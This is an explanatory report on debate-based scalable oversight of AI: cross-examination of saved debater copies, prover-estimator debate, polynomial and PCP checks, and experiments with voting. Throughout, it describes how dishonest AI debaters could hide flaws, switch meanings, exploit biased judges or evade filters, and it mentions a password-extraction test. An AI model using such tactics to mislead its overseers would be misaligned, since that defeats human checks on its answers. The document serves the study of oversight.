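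After ten rounds there are 1,024 short ranges, and roughly eight of them have a wrong count. The sums are correct at every level. The opponent knows the total is wrong but can't tell which half to dispute. If it chooses at random each time, it finds a wrong count in about one debate in 128.

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's report raised a similar objection about disputes between people. The reader argued that worldviews are nearly self-consistent, so wrong beliefs come in sets, and people use the other beliefs in the set to explain away any contradiction. Checking such a set for internal consistency reveals few errors. Finding them requires comparing the set with something outside it, such as an audited total or a judge's ruling.

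### Questioning an earlier copy of a debater

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguity. In their physics debates, a claim and its argument could total at most 250 characters, which left little room for definitions. One debate was about an iceberg that contained a large air bubble and floated in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows.

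If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the tub need not overflow. If the phrase includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the other side attacked. The judge couldn't simply rule against ambiguous debaters, because the honest one was also bound to be ambiguous in so little space.

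Under their rules, a debater can pick any earlier statement by the other side and ask about it in up to 200 characters. A copy of the other debater, saved just after it made that statement, answers under the same limit. The exchange takes place outside the main debate, and the judge sees it only if a debater quotes it.

In the toy debate about primes, the dishonest debater claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". This is true if the range includes 5, but then 5 is counted twice, because it is also in the count of primes up to 5. When asked what "between" means, the debater's copy says above 5 and up to 10. That makes the claim false, since 7 is the only prime in the range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

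The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which step the other side will attack. If it gives the same answer each time, the honest debater attacks whichever step that answer makes false. If its answers conflict, the honest debater can quote them. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle the details of its argument in advance or risk contradicting itself. It can also refuse to answer clearly, but the honest debater can quote the refusal if the dishonest one later relies on the point.

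Cross-examination can even commit a debater to details too numerous to write down. Suppose a debate is about a very long computation, and a full description of the computer's memory at any moment is too long for the judge to read. A liar summarises the memory at the start, middle and end. Each summary fits a huge number of exact states, so the opponent can't tell which half of the computation is false. But the opponent can ask a copy of the liar, saved at the start of the debate, for any single bit at any step. If the copy answers consistently, its answers fix an exact state for every step, and the opponent can work out where the computation goes wrong. Barnes and colleagues assume that the opponent can predict these answers and handle exponentially large objects.

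### Why the copies must not share their questions

Computer scientists studied a similar method long before AI debate. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. With one prover, the verifier can settle any problem in PSPACE, meaning any problem a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory. With several provers, it can settle any problem in NEXP, meaning any problem whose proposed solutions a computer could check in exponential time. *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) notes that having several provers lets the verifier use one to check the others' answers for consistency. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP in the same way.

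*Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026) describes a simple test of this kind. For example, two provers might falsely claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. A single prover could answer "red and blue" for every pair of neighbours, so the verifier asks one prover about two neighbours and the other about only one of them, chosen at random.

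The prover who is asked about a single region doesn't know which border the verifier is testing, so its answers amount to one fixed colouring of the map. At least one border in that colouring has the same colour on both sides. If the verifier picks that border, the provers must disagree about at least one of the two regions, and the verifier notices at least half the time. On a map with 100 borders, each attempt has at least a 1 in 200 chance of catching the lie.

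The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, and two copies of one language model in effect already have. But they must not learn each other's questions, or they could adjust their answers to match. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate proposes separating the copies by removing earlier messages from the model's context. A question's wording can still reveal information, for example that the meaning of "iceberg" matters.

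Debaters can also commit themselves by writing out their full arguments, which the other side can then quote. A reader suggested this to Barnes and Christiano, and a reply in the same thread agreed that it works, but only for arguments short enough to write out. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" for the method of the 2023 protocol, in which the judge checks only the step that the opponent disputes. For a circuit of a million logic gates, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits, 20 of which identify the gate.

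### What the human trials found

Before adding these rules, Barnes and colleagues tried free-text debates, which didn't work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject.

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the trials needed substitutes for cross-examination. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return to the disputed statement. The other debater confirms what the statement meant, and they redo the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back. In another version, each debater has a partner outside the room who sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers from the debater's notes.

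Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples. By then they had mostly given up statistical comparisons with large groups of judges and were testing new rules in debates among themselves. They therefore reported promising cases but no measured gain in accuracy.

They also suspected that the game has no stable solution. A debater does best when its answers match those of its own copies but the other debater, which is also a copy, can't predict them. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move but can't coordinate in secret. Training on such a game might never converge.

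Cross-examination also failed to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It can show that a debater is changing its story, but a debater who doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is doesn't need to change its story. In the puzzle about the two water pipes, a copy of the dishonest debater could have answered every question about Bernoulli's principle sincerely and consistently.

### Checking probabilities from one level to the next

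Prover-estimator debate deals with such arguments by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. The opponent only has to give probabilities, and the proponent has to say how they are wrong. In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate goes as follows:

1. The proponent answers the question, and the opponent gives a probability that the answer is yes. The proponent receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more the opponent agrees with it.
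2. The proponent says whether the opponent's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The opponent gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims. A trusted random draw picks one combination, and the combining rule turns it into an answer to the claim. On average, the proponent gains the difference between this result and the opponent's earlier probability if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses the difference if it predicted the wrong direction.
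4. The proponent chooses a subclaim. The opponent's probability for it carries over, and the process repeats.
5. At a leaf, a copy of the proponent with no other debate context supplies the evidence, and the judge rules on it. The proponent gains or loses the difference between the ruling and the opponent's last probability.

Whatever the proponent gains, the opponent loses. The stakes are multiplied by ρ, the limit on sensitivity, at each level down, so the judge's ruling counts most.

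In one example, a true claim has one level of three subclaims, all of which must be true, so ρ is 3. The stake is 1 at the leaf and 1/3 for the comparison between levels, and the initial reward is at most 1/9. The opponent dishonestly gives the claim a probability of 20%. It can stay consistent by splitting the other 80% equally among the three cases where exactly one subclaim is false. Each subclaim then has a probability of 73.3%, so an 80-point error on the claim becomes an error of about 27 points on each subclaim. The table shows what an honest proponent earns on average.

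| Opponent's probabilities | Initial reward | Comparison between levels | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim and every subclaim | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 20% for the claim, 73.3% for each subclaim | 0.022 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.289 |
| 20% for the claim, 100% for each subclaim | 0.022 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.289 |

The lie reduces the opponent's losses by 0.089 at the start but adds 0.267 to them later, whether the opponent keeps up the lie until the judge rules or returns to the truth before then. The stakes have to grow by a factor of ρ at each level because a lie can shrink by the same factor, which would otherwise reduce the later loss.

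Now suppose the claim is false because one of the three subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent gives the claim 0% and says that each subclaim is equally likely to be the false one, which makes each 67% likely to be true. These figures are consistent. If the proponent takes a subclaim to the judge and argues that its probability is too low, it gains 0.33 two thirds of the time and loses 0.67 the rest of the time, which averages to zero. The false answer therefore scores zero, compared with 0.111 for a correct one, without either debater having to find the false subclaim.

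Without the fresh copy at the leaf, the proponent could use different evidence in different branches, such as citing version 2 of the library when debating the trace and version 3 when debating the tests. A copy that hasn't seen the debate can't tailor its evidence to the branch, so its answers at all the leaves must come from one body of evidence.

### What the proof requires

Completeness requires an honest proponent to know the answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, and to have an argument within the sensitivity limit. If it meets both conditions, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing power the opponent has.

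Instead of these conditions, soundness requires an opponent whose errors the proponent cannot predict on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an opponent exists for any fixed proponent, and they bound how much more computation it needs. They construct it by starting from even odds and repeatedly correcting whichever error the proponent can exploit most. But the corrections require the true answers, so nobody can carry out this construction, and ordinary training would have to find the opponent some other way. The researchers recommend updating the opponent several times for each update to the proponent.

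The result also assumes the debaters are similar. A reader of the forum summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what happens if the proponent knows where the flaw is and the opponent doesn't. Irving replied that the two should have the same knowledge and methods, and that the guarantee fails if the proponent is a much stronger or very different model.

Li and colleagues add that the opponent's winning strategy may depend on the proponent's in complicated ways. They think this makes training harder than in their own protocol, where the opponent can follow the same rules against any proponent. Small errors in the opponent's probabilities can also outweigh the reward for a correct answer. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that guaranteed reward is 1/256, or about 0.004. If the proponent can predict that the opponent's probability for a leaf is one percentage point too low, it gains 0.01 there, about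 two and a half times as much.

### How checks can punish an honest debater

An honest debater can contradict itself by accident, so it matters who may demand a check. Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask a copy of its opponent the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. This works well against a liar, because an answer that the copy gives at least half the time has at least a 99.9% chance of appearing in ten tries. But if an honest debater misreads a question 5% of the time, a dishonest opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in ten. The judge's instructions make this worse, because the judge should assume that one debater never lies or misleads, and should rule against a debater on compelling evidence of either. Showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer but take more of the judge's time.

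Comparing more answers raises the chance of finding a contradiction, even when the debater is honest. If an honest debater's answers conflict in only 0.1% of pairs, 99 subclaims, which form 4,851 pairs, will contain about five contradictions. If a single contradiction lost the debate, almost every honest debater who had to answer that many questions would lose.

Ignoring small discrepancies isn't safe either. Suppose each count in a tree may differ by one from the sum of the two counts below it. After ten levels, the total can be wrong by 1,023 even if every leaf is correct, because at each level the errors in the two counts below add together and the liar can add one more.

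A debater who is losing also has reason to demand checks it doesn't need. In the version with partners, a challenger wins the debate if its own partner can tell which of two answers came from the debater's absent partner. A reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should challenge. Another reader suggested asking both partners a yes-or-no question and ending the debate if they disagree, but noted that a dishonest team could ask something so obscure that honest partners might well answer differently.

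Prover-estimator debate discourages pointless challenges because the proponent loses if it predicts the wrong direction for an error. It also makes the penalty proportional to the inconsistency, so a two-point slip brings a much smaller penalty than an 80-point lie. On average, an honest opponent loses nothing from random slips, only from predictable ones.

The judge's inconsistencies may be predictable too. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the forum summary, imagined a judge who finds positive-sounding claims probable and negative-sounding ones improbable. This judge might give an 80% chance that a bridge is safe and a 5% chance that it is unsafe. An honest opponent's probabilities must add up to 100%, so they differ from the judge's by at least 15 points in total. Even if the opponent divides those points evenly, giving 87.5% and 12.5%, its probabilities are 7.5 points above the judge's on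 both claims. A proponent who knows about the bias can take either claim to the judge and gain 0.075, 19 times the guaranteed reward of 1/256.

Irving agreed that this is a serious problem. Someone who followed every branch of the tree would still depend on the biased judge at the leaves, so the result could be unsafe before debate training plays any part.

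## Can an argument be written so that one flaw shows up in many places?

The trusted totals in the city budget forced a liar to alter at least four of the nine figures. Error-correcting codes do this on a larger scale by adding redundancy according to a mathematical rule. Anyone who changes one part of a message must then change most of the rest to keep obeying the rule, so a checker who reads a few random places will probably notice the changes.

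### Six numbers written as a polynomial

Suppose a proponent has to hand over six numbers, each from 0 to 100. Instead of listing them, it uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial,

p(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

and lists the value of p(x) for every x from 0 to 100. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. Because 101 is prime, these remainders form a field, in which the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing hold.

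A liar substitutes a different polynomial of degree at most 5. The difference between the true and false polynomials also has degree at most 5, so in a field it has at most 5 roots. The polynomials agree only at those roots, so their tables match at no more than 5 of the 101 points. If the checker can learn the true value at one random point, it detects the substitution with probability at least 96/101, or about 95%. With two independent random points, the substitution goes undetected at most 0.25% of the time.

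Most lies change more than the minimum of 96 entries. For example, adding 3 to a₂ changes the values by 3x², which is zero only at x = 0, so 100 of the 101 entries change. A liar can reach the minimum by adding 1 to a₅ and subtracting 1 from a₁, which leaves the values unchanged only at 0, 1, 10, 91 and 100.

Plain copying gives much less protection than a polynomial for the same amount of writing. Seventeen copies of the six numbers take up 102 entries. If a liar changes the same number in every copy, 17 entries are wrong, and a random check finds one of them only a sixth of the time. Comparing the copies reveals nothing because they still match, and adding more copies doesn't help. With a thousand numbers, a random check of the copies finds the change one time in a thousand, while a check of a polynomial over a field of about 20,000 elements still finds it about 95% of the time.

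The liar could also break the rule and alter a few entries of the table. This achieves little, because a table with up to 47 wrong entries is still closer to the true polynomial than to any other, so a reader can correct it. If every permitted polynomial conflicts with at least 48 entries, the checker can read six random entries, work out the only polynomial that fits them, and compare it with another random entry. This comparison finds a mismatch at least 47% of the time.

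### From numbers to arguments

The same idea works for the steps of a calculation. An invoice might have five lines, each with a price, a quantity and an amount that should equal price times quantity. Every number is below 101. If one line is wrong, a checker who recalculates one line at random finds the mistake 20% of the time.

Now let the proponent write the prices as a polynomial A of degree at most 4, whose values at x = 1 to 5 are the five prices. B does the same for the quantities and C for the amounts. If every line is right, A(x)B(x) − C(x) is zero at all five points, so it is a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5). The proponent supplies the other factor, H, of degree at most 3. The checker picks a random x and tests whether

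A(x)B(x) − C(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5) · H(x).

If even one line is wrong, no choice of H makes the two sides equal everywhere. Both sides have degree at most 8, so they agree at no more than 8 of the 101 points, and a check at one random point x detects the error at least 92% of the time. The proponent has to commit to all four polynomials before it learns x, because otherwise it could invent values that pass the check.

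Probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) extend this to any argument that a computer could check step by step. The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that a proponent can rewrite such an argument, with a manageable increase in length, so that a checker reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the argument is. The checker rejects any argument for a false claim at least half the time.

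But the invoice test finds only wrong multiplications. If the proponent invents a price and multiplies it correctly, every check passes.

### False answers from the judge

In a debate tree, the rest of the argument takes the judge's rulings as given. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, describe how a lying proponent can exploit this by carrying out the whole computation correctly but pretending that the judge gave a different answer to one question. The checker can discover the lie only by asking the judge that question. Goldwasser and Kalai credit the observation to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who proved that no method can check arbitrary computations of this kind with far fewer questions to the judge than the computation uses. This holds even if the checker can interrogate the proponent and the proponent has limited computing power.

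A debate can escape this impossibility result because an honest opponent can point to the false answer. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues try to remove the opponent because debate requires two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Their setup has a single proponent, a checker with little time, and a judge both can consult. To get around the impossibility result, they assume either that the computation tolerates some wrong answers or that the judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial.

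### When the result survives some wrong answers

The first assumption is the ε-robustness introduced earlier, where ε is the share of the judge's answers that can be wrong without changing the result. A wrong answer may change which questions come next, but Chen and colleagues count only the wrong answer itself toward ε. A computation in which one early answer determines everything that follows is therefore not robust.

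In their shortest protocol for this case:

1. The proponent carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the judge with its answer. It sends the checker a short fingerprint of the list, computed in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second list with the same fingerprint.
2. The proponent proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint that leads to the claimed result. This step uses a method published by Joe Kilian in 1992, which builds on PCPs.
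3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random. The proponent reveals them, and the judge answers those questions afresh. A single mismatch is enough for rejection.

If the claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. If the judge checks 2/ε answers at random, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. With ε = 1%, the judge answers 200 questions, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten million. Reducing the chance of a miss to 1% takes 459 questions.

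The fingerprint protects only against liars with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give two versions that hold against unlimited computing power but take longer. The table compares them, where 2^−σ is the chance of accepting a false claim.

| Assumption | Questions to the judge | Rounds of messages | Computing power of the liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | about σ/ε | grows with the depth of the computation | unlimited |
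| Robust, questions in d successive levels | about σd/ε | grows with d times the depth | unlimited |
| Robust, with a fingerprint | about 2/ε | fixed | limited |
| Judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial | 1 | grows slowly with the input | limited |

When questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest proponent could switch between slightly different versions of those answers during questioning. To prevent this, the proponent first sends a checksum for each level, based on the same kind of polynomial code used for the six numbers. Any two different lists of answers that are both close to the correct list have different checksums, so the proponent has to stick to one list.

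An honest proponent needs the judge's answer to every question on the list, even though the judge will rule on only a few hundred. An AI system would probably have to predict most of them. If it gets 1% of them wrong, 200 checks will find at least one mismatch 87% of the time, and the checker will then reject a correct result. Allowing a few mismatches would be fairer, but the checker would then need more rulings to tell honest mistakes from lies.

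The proponent also has to work through the whole tree. Li and colleagues point out that this method starts from a complete computation fixed in advance, while their debate builds the decomposition as it goes. In the earlier tree of width 99 and depth 3, with a two-thirds majority at each level, a liar has to falsify at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 leaves. Checking leaves drawn at random from the whole tree finds a false one about once in 198 rulings, compared with at least once in 64 debates under Li and colleagues' rules. Their proponent has to answer only 297 subclaims per debate.

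*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with a saved copy of the AI model. The proponent encodes its answers and a record of the computation in an error-correcting code, but doesn't send the result. To read an entry, the checker restores the model to its state just after the encoding and asks for that entry alone. As in cross-examination, the restored copy can't fit its answer to questions it hasn't seen. This works even if the proponent has unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the checker doesn't restore.

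Guan and colleagues tested the method with a simple image classifier as the judge. The largest computation consulted the judge 67 million times, and the checker needed a median of about 76 questions to limit the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion. So few questions are enough only if at least 30% of the answers in any false version are wrong. If the minimum were 1% (ε = 1%), the same protection would take about 2,760 questions. The method saved the checker computing time only when the computation consulted the judge more than about seven million times.

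All these methods work only if the proponent doesn't know in advance which answers the checker will examine. Goldwasser and Kalai compress the exchange into a single written proof, which the checker verifies with a secret key that determines which answers it examines. They also prove that no fixed public procedure can check such proofs for robust computations in general with few questions and only a short set of public parameters, so secrecy or randomness is hard to avoid. Their counterexample is a majority vote over many answers.

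### When the judge's answers follow a polynomial

If the judge's answers have enough mathematical structure, one question can check all of them, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. For example, working modulo 101, suppose the correct answer to question x is always x². A computation uses the answers to questions 2, 5 and 7, which are 4, 25 and 49.

The proponent writes the questions as a polynomial G of degree at most 2, with G(1) = 2, G(2) = 5 and G(3) = 7. It writes the answers as a polynomial F, which should equal G(z)² for every z and so has degree at most 4. It commits to both and proves that the computation reaches the claimed result with these questions and answers. The checker then picks a random z, say 10. Working modulo 101, G(10) is 94, so the checker asks the judge question 94. The answer is 94², which is 49, so F(10) must also be 49.

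If the proponent claims that the answer to question 5 is 26, F and G² become different polynomials that agree at no more than 4 points, so one random question detects the false answer at least 96% of the time. In practice the field would be far larger. With a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a million questions, and a judge whose answers follow a polynomial of degree 20, the chance that this comparison misses a single false answer is below one in 10³¹.

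Chen and colleagues suggest using this for databases, since any table of yes-or-no entries can be extended to a low-degree polynomial in several variables. But someone the checker trusts has to evaluate that polynomial at a random point, which generally means combining all the entries. The database's owner could do that.

### Why human verdicts don't fit

In the example, the checker used the formula to choose question 94, and the answer was useful only because it had to fit the other three. No such formula connects human verdicts. If question 2 is whether a server runs a certain version of a library and question 5 is whether a test covers a certain function, question 94 may be a meaningless string of characters. A judge who answered it anyway would produce a number unrelated to the other verdicts.

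One can always draw a polynomial through a person's verdicts, as with a database, but evaluating it at a random point would require that person's verdict on every possible question. So the earlier limit on debates with a black-box judge still applies to people, whose answers one can learn only by asking.

Developers have the code of a language model used as a judge, so the model is not a black box in this sense. A proponent could in principle prove what the model would answer without running it in front of the checker. This would not prove that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues would like to extend their method to judges whose answers a simple machine-learning model could learn, but leave this open.

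Goldwasser and Kalai deal with false answers differently, by having the judge digitally sign every question and answer. A proponent then can't invent an answer without forging a signature. The computation no longer has to be robust, and anyone can check the proof without asking the judge anything. This works well when the answers come from a database or a measuring instrument. It saves a human judge little work, because the judge still has to answer and sign every question the computation uses, including every leaf of a tree with a million leaves.

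### Proving some subclaims and debating the rest

Debaters could still use exact methods for the parts of a tree that don't depend on human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express an "optimistic hope" that every relevant problem either depends precisely on all its subclaims, like a mathematical proof, or does not, like a conclusion from noisy experiments. If so, the split mentioned earlier could cover them all, with machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. Debaters could write the proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step.

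Proofs that a program can check would remove much of the sensitivity that makes long arguments hard to debate. Suppose a claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 papers, and each paper rests on a derivation of 99 steps, all of them necessary. The sensitivities of the two levels are 4 and 99, so a spot-check debate through both is guaranteed only a 1 in 396 chance of catching a lie. If a program checks the derivations, the guaranteed chance rises to 1 in 4.

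However, a machine-checked proof establishes only the formal statement, and someone has to decide whether that statement matches the original claim. For example, a proponent might prove that a program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. The judge has to catch such omissions, and a single one can make the whole proof irrelevant.

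The proof also needs premises. In the speed-limit example, a program could verify the calculation showing that accidents fell, assuming that the police register is complete and the streets are comparable. Those two premises would go to debate. Replacing 99 steps with two premises is a large improvement, but an engineering argument may depend on thirty uncertain premises all being true. The sensitivity at that level is then 30, even if a program has verified the reasoning that connects them.

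No proof can establish an exact fact about the world, such as the library version in the software debate. A signed report from the server could settle the version without a human ruling, provided the server reports its state correctly.

A dishonest proponent might try to avoid the proof requirement by presenting a delicate chain of reasoning as a matter of judgment. The limit on sensitivity would prevent this, but it would also reject honest arguments that are long chains of uncertain steps, such as a reconstruction of how an accident happened. Such arguments belong to neither of the two classes.

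## What have experiments on voting and consistency checks found?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of either remedy. Such a test would run adversarial debates about the same claims in front of the same judge, changing only how many decompositions the proponent has to offer or whether the opponent may compare sibling subclaims. Some of the claims would have to be false, with a proponent who is trying to hide the flaw. The existing evidence is indirect. Most of it concerns honest mistakes, and much of it comes from systems with no debaters.

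Debate experiments have mainly varied how long the debaters argue and how good the judge is. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, weaker models judged stronger models' answers to code and logic problems. Adding a critic significantly improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models. A single critique produced most of the gain, and leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found rebuttals more useful when the judge was weak. Training with a weakened judge and a rebuttal reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. A forum post, *debate with self play best of n optimization*, suggests that deeper debates are harder to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes, though extending a debate about one argument does not supply a second argument.

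*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests whether a corrected belief spreads to sibling subtopics. After a debate about one subtopic, the judges answer a question about another subtopic of the same topic. This tests the judges' beliefs rather than whether a debater's answers are consistent with each other. UK AISI describe a flaw that a test of debaters could check for. A debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims, making an invalid argument look valid, and a judge who sees only the leaves might not notice.

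### Two experiments with trees

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The models debated whether a given answer to a multiple-choice question was correct. At the leaf, a stronger model made several separate checks, and the majority decided. The experiment combined adversarial roles, a tree, a judge and a vote, but they did not compare the vote with a single check.

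Training failed before voting could make a difference. The opponent's accuracy hovered around 60%, and the proponent's average reward stayed near or below zero. The subclaims also became less relevant to the claims they were supposed to support. Voting can't fix that, because even a correct majority verdict on an irrelevant leaf subclaim gives no evidence about the claim above it.

Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, but the debaters may simply have been too small and too briefly trained. They had between one and eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the main run lasted at most 100 training rounds. The opponent also learned from the correct answers to the subclaims, whereas in the original protocol it gains whatever the proponent loses. Nobody planted hidden flaws. The experiment shows that small models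 are hard to train for this game, but not how well-trained debaters would behave.

The closest thing to a test of redundancy comes from fact-checking. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write arguments for and against a claim. A judge model compared each supporting argument with each attacking one, and a formula combined the results into a score for the claim. The paper tested a small tree with one argument on each side, a wider tree with two on each side, and two separate small trees with their scores averaged.

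The experiment compared all three versions on 27 combinations of dataset, writer and judge. Two trees did better than one in 13 combinations, did worse in 13 and tied in one. On average, two trees were 0.8 percentage points less accurate than one. The wider tree beat the small one in 19 combinations, but by only 0.4 points on average. Each dataset has about 500 claims, so a gap of a point or two in any one combination could easily be due to chance.

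This is weak evidence against redundancy. The same model wrote both trees from the same prompt with little randomness, so the second tree probably repeated much of the first. There were also only two scores, and outvoting a bad score takes at least three. Finally, the model argued both sides but was not rewarded for winning, so its errors were not deliberate.

Adding a second level to the tree reduced accuracy more. With the strongest judge, average accuracy fell from 69% to 56%, and it fell in all 15 comparisons. The scoring probably caused this rather than the depth, because an older method that scores each argument separately went from 65% to 66% with the same change. The largest model was right 79.5% of the time when Wadhwa and colleagues simply asked it whether each claim was true, compared with 74.7% with the small tree.

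### A million steps without an error

Voting has had its clearest success on a very long puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of 2025 usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out a whole solution by themselves.

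Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. They repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the right answer wins the vote with probability

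1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

About one in a thousand answers of normal length was wrong. At that rate, the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is practically zero with no vote, 35% with a margin of two votes, and 99.9% with a margin of three. A puzzle a thousand times longer would need a margin only one vote larger. The necessary margin grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s ln s. As with the chains of steps discussed earlier, this is far less than the k^d pieces of evidence each leaf needs in a voting tree.

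With a margin of three, the system made every move correctly. It settled most steps after three valid answers, although one took 18 rounds.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this in advance by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times. But the sample was too small to show that errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.1%, each run contains about ten mistakes. Even if a tenth of them were shared, only about one step would be wrong in both runs, so a test of this size would often find none.

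The full puzzle revealed shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The number was much higher when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Some steps were unusually hard for the model for no apparent reason.

Their remedy, "red-flagging", was to discard any answer that was too long or in the wrong format and ask again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong around 10% of the time. They were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the overall error rate, but doing so reduced the number of steps with two wrong answers. This works because an honestly confused model tends to ramble. A debater trying to mislead would soon learn to avoid the filter by giving short, correctly formatted answers.

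### Known steps and disputed steps

The puzzle had no debaters, no judge, and nobody trying to make the system fail. Voting was also easier than it would be for an argument, because every position has one correct next move under the given strategy. Two correct answers therefore match exactly, and a program can count the votes. The researchers could also measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the answer to every step.

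Above all, the strategy fixed the steps in advance. In a debate, the proponent writes the steps, and the debaters often disagree about whether those steps support the claim. Voting helps correct errors in checking the steps, but not errors in choosing them. In the earlier example of a change to a computer program, if the proponent leaves out the function that contains the bug, a thousand voters can check the remaining functions, agree about each one and still approve a faulty change.

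Meyerson and colleagues treat finding a good decomposition as a separate open problem. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, some agents proposed decompositions and others voted to choose one. Meyerson and colleagues describe the results as promising. Voting selects a single decomposition and discards the others, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when several decompositions support the same conclusion. It also tests voting only on arithmetic, where answers are easy to check with a calculator.

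### Voting on finished answers

In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) used votes to filter whole answers. One copy of a model writes an answer, several other copies vote on whether it is acceptable, and the first copy tries again if too few approve.

One paper tested voting on two tasks in which a user deliberately tries to mislead the model. In the first, the user insists on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Without voting, GPT-4o mini gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. With six voters, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong. In the second, a customer tries to get a password out of a chatbot running GPT-3.5. This succeeded 22% of the time without voting and 3.2% with it. The paper states that acceptance required four approvals out of six, but its predicted failure rates fit a threshold of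 three.

Watts and Sokol used two methods to predict these results. The simpler one assumes that every bad answer is equally likely to fool a voter. The more careful one gives each sampled answer its own approval rate, so some bad answers can be much more convincing than others. For the password task, the simpler method predicted a failure rate of 2.2% and the more careful one predicted 4.2%. The actual rate was between the two.

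The two methods differ much more when the target is stricter. To reduce password leaks to one in a trillion, the simple method predicts that the system would need 41 times as much compute as an unchecked answer, and the careful method predicts 160 times. Even the careful estimate is based on only 50 sampled answers. A sample that small would probably miss a rare bad answer that voters prefer to any good one, and adding voters would make the system more likely to choose that answer. The attacks in these tests were also fixed messages, whereas a proponent in training would keep changing its arguments until it found one that the voters preferred.

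More discussion between models doesn't reliably help either. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havránek and Iršová (2026) took 44 meta-analyses in economics and asked the papers' authors to rank three AI reports on their own work by usefulness. Their answer to the title's question is "Probably not". In this study, "debate" means several models discussing a paper, with no dishonest side, and a report can be useful without being accurate.

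### Trees that combine confidence

A tree can also produce a probability instead of a verdict. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely it is that an AI agent completed a task, using only the record of what the agent did. A language model splits the claim "the agent succeeded" into subclaims that must all be true, attaches evidence from the record to each leaf, and gives each leaf a probability. The method then multiplies these probabilities together.

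The table compares this with simpler methods on three sets of tasks. All the methods use Qwen-3.8 27B. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and actual success rate, so lower is better. The ranking score is the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher probability than a failed one, and guessing scores 0.50.

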